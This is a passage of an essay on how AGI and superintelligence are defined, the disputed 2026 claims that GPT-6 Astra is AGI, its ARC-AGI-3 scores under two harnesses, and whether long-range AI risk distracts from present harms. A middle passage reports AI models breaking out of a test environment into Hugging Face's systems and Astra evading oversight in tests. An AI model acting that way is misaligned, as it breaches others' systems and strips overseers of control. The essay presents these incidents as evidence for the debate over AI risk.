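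The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be 9 for A and 0 for B. But it would also be 0 for an assistant that was perfect except that it could not hear, and plenty of deaf adults are well educated and generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, which is reasonable, but quoting the total without the ten scores leaves out most of the information.

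The score also has a ceiling for each ability. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model that settles famous conjectures would still get 10. That makes sense for measuring how far a system is from AGI, but it means the score can't measure superintelligence. A system well short of 100% could also be far better than people at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. A score of 57% doesn't mean that a system is slightly more than half as useful as a person. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

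### Profiles, and a higher bar for superintelligence

In March 2026, a DeepMind group that included Shane Legg proposed measuring AI systems on ten separate faculties, without combining the results into a total (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). The faculties include perception, learning, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and control over it. Testers would give the AI private tasks that it could not have seen in training, and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty.

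The result is a profile of a system's performance across ten faculties. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work, however well it does in the others. Assistant B would therefore fail on memory despite its 90%. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half the people in the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in it.

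This seems the best of the designs so far, mainly because it compares the AI with real people, which Burnell and colleagues say earlier proposals did not do robustly enough. But it is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and did not consider existing benchmarks good enough to produce a reliable profile of any system.

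*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, is the most detailed recent account of what lies beyond AGI. It sets AGI at roughly the level of the median human and describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This is a higher bar than Bostrom's. An AI that outdid the world's best chemist, lawyer and manager, each at their own work, could meet his definition, but it would not meet the paper's if a drug company with 50,000 staff could still do things that the AI couldn't.

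The bar for AGI is set so low and the bar for superintelligence so high that much of AI development falls between the two. A forecast that "AGI will arrive by 2028" may be modest or startling, depending on whether the forecaster's standard is an average office worker or the best scientist in every field.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. He said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge for themselves. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than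 any person could.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and profits when companies believe such claims. TechSpot pointed out that this was Huang's second announcement of AGI that year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. The change in grounds suggests that he was not applying a fixed test.

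That same month President Trump proposed calling frontier AI "super intelligence", so prominent people were by then using both "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" for products already on sale. If Trump's usage spread, a law about superintelligence might cover the chatbot that a teenager uses for homework. A politician who said that superintelligence was already putting people out of work and one who said that it was decades away could both be right, because they would be using the word differently.

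AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold in their announcements. The society therefore compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Some of these tests are poorly suited to a language model. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

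Astra's results vary widely across tests. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 41.4% on AutomationBench, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. With tools, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The society concluded that these results are evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested Astra on others and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

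OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built from real professional tasks, would be an obvious place to look for evidence that a system meets this definition. But OpenAI announced the AGI era without giving a GDPval result for Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

The critics who spoke to Information Age gave different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities and was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few trivial failures would not show that Astra lacks general intelligence, because people have them too. Most adults, for example, misjudge the length of two lines in a well-known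 optical illusion. Walsh's objection is much stronger if Astra fails at something like learning on the job, which a great deal of work requires.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to OpenAI's definitions themselves. Which work counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions, so what qualifies as AGI under the charter could change even if the AI didn't. The charter's definition also leaves out care, ethical judgement and other things that markets price badly. She thinks Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But if no definition is stable enough, nobody can say whether Astra has achieved AGI.

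Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had co-written *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks, but in this dispute he relied on ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects to Marcus's own standard, arguing that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because the tasks include Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and a test that almost every human would fail is a poor measure of human-level AI.

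OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

### One model, two scores

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark as 99.9%. On the same day, the foundation that runs the benchmark also published a score of 62.7%. Both figures are correct, and the difference between them illustrates how hard it is to say what "a system" can do.

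The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of small turn-based games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The games use no language and require no knowledge of the world, so a model can't succeed by recalling text it was trained on. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, so a player who finishes every game but wastes many actions will score badly.

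A language model does not automatically remember its previous move. The surrounding software, called a harness, controls what the model receives with each request. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and after each move the model loses any plan it didn't write down. The other arrangement, a "provider adapter", uses features that OpenAI built for its own products. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes older material when the record gets too long.

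OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked out each game afresh at every turn because the harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common set-up without any company's special settings makes the comparison between companies fair.

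ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks the scores down by how much reasoning Astra was allowed to do. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. Astra evidently had little trouble with the games themselves but struggled to play them when its only memory was its own notes.

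The standard harness is clearly better for ranking companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI systems with people, since nobody wiped the human testers' memories between moves. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing whole systems, including built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Here, however, the adapter supplied only memory. Even 62.7% may not be below the human level, because OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%, although on a different set of the games.

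Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used their median number of actions on each level as the human baseline. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledged that it was wrong.

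Newer models have raised both scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the foundation released on December 4, and the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
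| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The top-ranked model is OpenAI's newest with the adapter and Anthropic's without it. But the harness can't explain all of the progress, because with the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% less than two months later.

ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Walsh similarly says that the benchmark measures how well a system adapts to something new but leaves out many other parts of intelligence. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

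### Famous proofs and ordinary software

The systems of 2026 look most like superintelligence in mathematics. An OpenAI model proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Genewein and colleagues list other feats of the year, including several hundred mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch, many in a form a computer can check.

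Astra's results on practical computer tasks are much weaker. Besides the OSWorld and AutomationBench scores, AGI Society lists 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer through typed commands, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The best of the four scores, on OSWorld 2.0, was more than 27 points below a perfect score.

So AI can help to settle a mathematical question that went unanswered for more than 160 years, but it still makes mistakes in operating ordinary software. One likely reason is that a proof has a precise criterion for success, so a model can try thousands of approaches and a proof checker can reject the bad ones. An agent filling out a form usually has no such checker, and a form with a mistake in it can look finished. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team similarly said the year's advances showed that AI can work exhaustively through open problems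 once someone has formalised them.

Comparing these results requires caution, partly because they don't all come from the same system. AGI Society notes that an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Alpöge's proof was a collaboration, so it does not show what Claude could have done alone. A score of 60% on one benchmark may also be a greater achievement than 90% on another, since the designers of each test choose its difficulty.

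Even so, the overall pattern fits the savant systems that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe much better than it fits the idea that AI first matches people at everything and only then surpasses them. If AGI requires competence across roughly the human range of tasks, the published evidence does not show that any system had reached it by December 2026. But that evidence is incomplete, because researchers have not directly tested even Astra on every proposed component of general intelligence.

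### Which premises are still speculative

Critics of long-range work on AI often call its subject speculative. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the word applied to nearly every step of the argument. It now applies to only some steps, so critics who use it should say which steps they mean.

AI can now surpass the best human experts at some demanding intellectual work, and general-purpose models can have dangerous abilities. Under its safety rules, OpenAI reserves its "critical" cybersecurity rating for a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that Astra was the first to receive that rating. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet.

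Some AI systems have also gone beyond the limits that people set for them. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. None of this is loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. But these cases are relevant to two of their three conditions, the ability to undermine control and the tendency to do so, and researchers can now study both in actual models.

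Bostrom's feedback loop is under way as well, and OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. How far the loop will go can only be forecast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about 1.5 a year, larger investment by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3. The combined factor is about 11, which they round down to 10. If that continued for three years, developers would have a thousand times as much effective computing power as today. But nobody knows how much more capable this would make AI systems, and Genewein and colleagues consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

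Some of their forecasts require no new AI abilities. If the cost of running a given AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, something that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. A small business or a criminal gang would then be able to afford uses of AI that only a government or a giant company can afford now. That danger is hard to classify as either a present harm or a long-range risk, because it lies in the future but comes from AI no more capable than today's.

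The arrival of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is also a forecast, and so is the claim that people could not regain control of it. Human extinction differs from the other forecasts because there will never be past cases from which to calculate how often it happens. Estimates of its probability must rest on arguments about what much more capable systems would do, and today's models are the only available evidence.

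## The arguments for and against the distraction claim

Critics who call talk of superintelligence a distraction rely on four premises, though few of them set all four out:

1. Some resource, such as research money or lawmakers' time, is limited.
2. Talk of long-range risks uses up part of it.
3. Present harms would otherwise have received that part.
4. It would have done more good there.

The first three premises are empirical, although the third is hard to check because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. The last depends on judgements that spending records cannot settle, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how much anyone can do about it now, and how to weigh people wronged today against people who might die later.

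Anyone who uses the word "distraction" here assumes the last premise. If a doctor leaves a patient with a sprained wrist to treat someone who is bleeding heavily, the first patient loses the doctor's time, but nobody would say the doctor got distracted. Similarly, a person can accept that work on long-range risks takes money from work on present harms and still think the money well spent.

### Neglect and displacement

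Crawford and Calo (2016) made an early, detailed case for the distraction claim in the journal Nature. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that year. They concluded that the field had no agreed method for assessing AI's lasting effects on people, even though hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using it. They argued that public debate was mostly about hypothetical situations, above all a machine taking over the world.

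One of Crawford and Calo's examples is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The program had learned from the hospital's records of patients who needed further care. Asthmatic patients rarely appeared in those records because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. To understand the mistake, a researcher had to know how both the hospital and the program worked. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for much more research of this kind, drawing on law, sociology and anthropology.

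Crawford and Calo's article shows that researchers were neglecting deployed AI, but it doesn't show that interest in superintelligence was the cause. They describe two other habits that contributed. Companies often did just enough to follow the law and avoid bad publicity, and designers who consulted the public tended to assume that the system would be built. Either habit could have led to the neglect even if nobody had heard of superintelligence. Their complaint about hypothetical cases also covers the "trolley problem", a 1967 thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one. Commentators had applied it to driverless cars, which have nothing to do with superintelligence.

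In June 2023 Nature published an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. According to Swoboda and colleagues, one of its two main complaints was that doomsday talk encourages nations to race each other to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The other was that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

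*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains more clearly why resources are scarce. It responds to a 2023 statement, signed by some of the field's top experts, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study everything, and funding has to follow priorities. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. Richards and colleagues object to ranking existential risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they do not want research on it to stop.

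They also give an example that does not depend on money or time being scarce. A government worried about an AI that escapes human control might restrict companies from publishing their models for anyone to download, which could make it harder to keep AI systems transparent and to prevent monopolies. Action on a long-range risk would then make present harms worse, so critics have a reason to object to particular policies even if the distraction claim is false.

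Swoboda and colleagues examine four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk. The first is more investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both this growth and the wider worry about extinction. The second is the dominance of executives in policy debates. Executives have long been influential in other industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down.

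The third supposed effect is that companies steer discussion towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues answer that companies can't ignore present embarrassments, and cite Google, which withdrew an image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. The fourth is that politicians legislate for future AI and neglect the present. The counterexample is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

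The answer on investment is convincing, but the one on politicians is weaker. The vetoed bill had already taken up legislators' time, and although the bills on deepfakes show that present harms received some attention, they may still have received less than they otherwise would have. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a developer worried about today's models might remove biased material from the training data, while one worried about superintelligence might consider that ineffective.

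### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

O'Sullivan is concerned more with power than with budgets. He argues that debating whether AGI will kill everyone leaves out the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. He thinks a safety team gives a company moral cover, because ordinary regulation looks trivial next to preventing extinction. Forecasts that AGI is five to twenty years away also suit companies, since that is soon enough to justify huge investments but too distant for anyone to hold the forecasters to account.

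O'Sullivan adds that money has shaped research. Donors sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have put significant sums into AI safety, and young academics follow funding and prestige. This is the most useful part of his case because others can check it against records of grants and careers.

His other claims are harder to assess because an executive's interest in a belief doesn't show that the belief is false or that it has the effect the executive wants. Companies that sell chatbots also have a reason to want regulators to believe the opposite, that the gravest warnings about AI are fantasy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote with Richards that extinction should not be a global priority, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg expressed similar scepticism while he was Meta's president of global affairs. On the other side,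 Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

O'Sullivan can reply that intentions matter less than where governments impose legal duties. He notes that US President Joe Biden's executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour but imposed its firmest duties on developers of very large models. This is better evidence than counting how often a document mentions bias, since a government can express concern without acting on it. We would still need to know whether officials would have imposed firmer duties on, say, users of hiring software if nobody had been worried about larger models.

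### How unlikely a disaster has to be before we can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics have overlooked a basic rule of risk management. According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting a bed. Courts err in the opposite direction, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price concludes that people who want to set the risk of extinction aside must meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to take it seriously.

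Price suggests a rough number for that standard. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as an upper limit on the extinction risk we could accept from AI. For comparison, NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the risk was closer to 1 in 100. In 1986 the shuttle Challenger exploded and killed its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make its seals fail.

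Price is right that the editors of Nature could not have known that the risk from AI was below 1 in 10 million. But his rule only identifies which dangers deserve attention, not how much they deserve. Richards and colleagues also want some research on unlikely extinction events. They compare superintelligence to an asteroid strike, which could destroy humanity but which society spends relatively little on. So both sides can accept the rule and still disagree about whether AI safety should get $10 million or $10 billion.

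In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for restraint. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products, and expect the whole process to take decades. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 do not refute this forecast, because they are evidence of what models can do, not of how quickly organisations will change.

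Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Price's argument leaves out the harm that a false alarm about AI could do. A patient who stays overnight with harmless chest pain loses one night, but if a government allowed only three companies to build powerful AI and the danger proved imaginary, those companies might dominate the economy for a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

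"AI as Normal Technology" presents its view as the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. Someone could agree that AI will most likely resemble electricity and still think there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. The paper's argument also does not depend on the distraction claim. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote it, has said publicly that he was wrong about distraction, and that AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work.

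The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the reasons for expecting a catastrophe at all. Many warnings about superintelligence rest on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal and that capable AI systems will therefore seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad replies that a catastrophe requires much more, because an AI system would have to want power so badly that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

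Defenders of the warnings answer that AI systems often learn the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, but it began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad considers this a poor guide to advanced AI because the program was simple. He argues that language models understand a great deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

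Thorstad is right that wanting some power is different from wanting all of it. His conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what it will do when it acts on its own. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for example, could presumably have explained why breaking into other people's computers is wrong. Under Price's rule, sceptics must also show that the danger is negligible, and finding a flaw in an argument for the danger does not show that. Thorstad himself concludes only that doubts about existential risk make it relatively more attractive to work on other problems.

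### A thousand lives or a small chance of saving everyone

We can compare the two kinds of work with some invented numbers. A foundation can afford only one of two efforts. The first, perhaps a project to correct faulty hospital software, will certainly save 1,000 lives. The second will slightly reduce the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. If *p* is the reduction, the two efforts save the same number of lives on average when

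8,000,000,000 × *p* = 1,000

so *p* is 0.000000125, or 1.25 in 10 million.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Better choice by this measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | Hospital software |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | Hospital software |
| 1.25 in 10 million | 1,000 | Neither |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | Preventing extinction |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | Preventing extinction |

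Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, say that people can think extinction worth preventing without considering it likely. A very large loss multiplied by a very small probability can still give a large expected loss.

The break-even figure is close to Price's limit of 1 in 10 million, but his limit applies to the size of the danger, while the break-even figure is the size of the reduction in the danger. If the danger were exactly 1 in 10 million, an effort that removed it completely would save an expected 800 lives, and the hospital software would still be the better choice. So even a danger that is too large to ignore by Price's standard may not justify taking this money from the hospital.

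#### Whether the effort would work

If the chance of extinction is 10%, the foundation needs to remove only one part in 800,000 of it to break even. Much research achieves nothing, so even this small reduction isn't guaranteed. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars because he thought the problem was too remote to work on productively. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites the reply that people are already spending heavily on ever more capable AI, which is more like moving everyone to Mars without planning what they will breathe.

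Ng's objection is weaker now than when he made it in 2015, because researchers can now study models that evade oversight. But the foundation still has to estimate how likely its own project is to succeed. If the project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a safety technique that companies adopt, and the technique would reduce the chance of extinction by 2 in 10,000, the expected reduction is 2 in 10 million. That is equivalent to saving 1,600 lives, more than the hospital software would save.

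The result changes if the project could do damage. Nature's editors thought that talk of doomsday fuels a race to build AI. If there is also a 1-in-2,000 chance that publicity for the project speeds up the race and raises the risk of extinction by 2 in 10,000, the project loses half its benefit and is worth 800 lives, fewer than the alternative. The calculation depends heavily on the chance of such a backfire, about which the foundation would have little evidence.

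#### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Preventing extinction is the better choice if a project reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in a million, but the hospital is better if the reduction is 1 in 10 million, and nobody can tell by observation which figure is right. Richards and colleagues compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because we would suffer an infinite loss if we wrongly disbelieved. On this reasoning, any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every ordinary concern, so a person who accepts the wager should give up family and politics and become a monk.

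Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the coming century at 1 in 10. The example also involves a finite number of lives, 8 billion, so a small enough probability would not matter. But Price's answer addresses the size of the risk, while the foundation is paying to change that risk, and one grant may have only a minute effect even on a risk of 1 in 10.

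The foundation would do better to estimate the total risk and the share of it that a project could remove, because researchers can at least argue about each figure separately. A project that removes one part in 20,000 of a 10% risk saves 40,000 expected lives. If arguments like Thorstad's persuade the foundation that the risk is only 0.1%, the same project saves 400, and the hospital is the better choice. So where the money should go can depend on whether AI would seek power, which philosophers dispute.

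#### What people are owed now

The calculation counts only deaths and treats them all alike. It therefore omits many present harms, such as an extra year in prison for a defendant whom software wrongly labels high-risk. Crawford and Calo cite a 2016 investigation of software that American judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The software wrongly labeled black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

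Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) write in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that concentrating on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to the people AI is affecting today. Prunkl and Whittlestone add that some people believe society should prioritize the worst off. The calculation can partly account for this belief. Suppose the foundation counts each disadvantaged person's life twice, and that everyone the hospital software would save is disadvantaged, as is a tenth of humanity. The 1,000 lives then count as 2,000 and the 8 billion as 8.8 billion, so the break-even reduction rises to about 2.3 in 10 million.

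Justice requires more than extra weight, though. A court that relies on discriminatory software wrongs the defendants and owes them a remedy, regardless of what the same money could achieve elsewhere. A bank could not excuse discriminatory lending by donating the cost of fixing it to research on superintelligence. Governments therefore have a powerful reason to enforce existing rights, whatever they believe about extinction. The argument applies less to a foundation that has wronged nobody and is deciding whom to help.

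#### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all future human lives. If the foundation counts 72 billion future people along with the 8 billion alive today, the stakes are ten times as high and the break-even reduction falls to 1.25 in 100 million. O'Sullivan objects that this kind of reasoning gives more weight to hypothetical people than to the suffering of real ones. Some philosophers whom Thorstad cites go further and deny that adding happy people makes the world better, in which case people who are never born lose nothing.

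Leaving future people out of the calculation only returns the break-even figure to 1.25 in 10 million, since 8 billion living people would still die. Whether to count future people matters most when the danger is remote or very small. Someone who thinks, as Hubinger does, that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade has ample reason for concern even if only living people count.

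### When present harms take attention from long-range risks

If money and attention are limited, present harms can also draw them away from long-range risks. Richards and colleagues disagree, arguing that giving priority to existential risk may weaken efforts against known harms but "the converse is not true". They reason that extinction is so severe in theory that it can distort public understanding, research funding and regulation. Experiments can test part of this claim by measuring whether people who read about extinction become less worried about present harms.

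In politics, there are good reasons to expect present harms to draw attention away from superintelligence instead. Present harms have victims who can sue, speak to journalists and vote, while superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the COVID-19 pandemic as an illustration, since some writers warned then that governments were neglecting less immediate dangers such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. They did not measure how much attention those problems lost, so the example does not settle which effect is stronger, but it makes it hard to believe that attention shifts only from present harms to future ones.

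Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that critics are wrong to assume scarcity, because work on building safe machines also helps with bias, privacy and job losses. They add that starting early does little harm if the dangers of superintelligence are easy to avert, whereas starting late could do great harm if they are difficult. Yet they also suggest that work on AI risk should come to dominate, because safe superintelligence might help to solve all the other existential threats. This is hard to reconcile with their claim about scarcity. If long-range work dominates, other work will receive a smaller share, and its supporters can reasonably ask what they will lose.

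### Attempts to reconcile the two kinds of work

Prunkl and Whittlestone try to reduce the conflict by mapping research on two axes, how advanced the AI is and how far into the future its effects reach, instead of dividing it into near-term and long-term camps. They place the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, under current systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, works on long-lasting effects of AI at every level of capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone's own research is mostly about the lasting effects of current and moderately advanced systems, which they thought others had neglected.

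The map makes it easier to see work that belongs to neither camp, such as research on how today's data collection will change people's expectations of privacy over decades. It does not remove the tension between studying well-understood problems and studying those that could be most extreme, which Prunkl and Whittlestone think may be a central cause of the divide. They recommend that researchers state their assumptions, so that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance do not mistake this for a disagreement about whether poor defendants matter.

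Other writers look for practical connections between present and future harms. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Price quotes, point out that decisions about technology made now can heavily constrain later ones. If a government gives inspectors the right to examine hiring software, for instance, it will have trained staff and legal precedents when it needs to examine something more dangerous. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

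Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the connection more precise with Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI systems already in use can also be risk factors. Social media companies use AI to select posts that hold people's attention, and these are often divisive or false. A population that no longer agrees on basic facts might then refuse vaccines or quarantine during a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19.

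They also describe other routes. Competition over AI could increase tension between nuclear powers. It could also tempt developers to neglect safety, and that neglect would become more dangerous if they later built AGI. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. Only the route through AGI requires AI to become more capable than it was in 2022.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms might add up to a catastrophe. In the familiar scenario, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligent system destroys or permanently cripples humanity in one abrupt event. In the "accumulative" scenario, smaller disruptions spread through connected institutions and reinforce each other, making society steadily more fragile until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

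Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable alone, but each makes the others harder to solve. For example, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to persuade people to accept painful economic reforms.

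If Kasirzadeh is right, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton drew too sharp a line between his worries and those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of talk about extinction, when he said that hers were not "existentially serious". The foundation's calculation would change too. If correcting hospital software saved 1,000 lives and also made society resilient enough to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, it would save 1,800 lives in expectation. The rival project would then have to reduce the chance of extinction by 2.25 in 10 million to match that.

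But neither Kasirzadeh nor Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give probabilities for the plausible routes to catastrophe they describe, so their work can't show that fighting misinformation reduces the chance of extinction more than research on controlling AI does. Work on present harms also has value apart from its effect on existential risk. Kasirzadeh accepts that many social harms have no existential implications, and a family wrongly refused a mortgage has a legitimate complaint even if the refusal poses no danger to civilisation.

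Concerns about present harms and long-range risks are easiest to reconcile when the same work addresses both. Richards and colleagues, despite their doubts about superintelligence, support research on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI, which could protect people from fraud now and from more capable systems later. The concerns are hardest to reconcile when a measure reduces a long-range risk but worsens a present harm, as restrictions on publishing models might. Governments would then have to decide how much transparency and competition to give up for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure.

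## Experiments on whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

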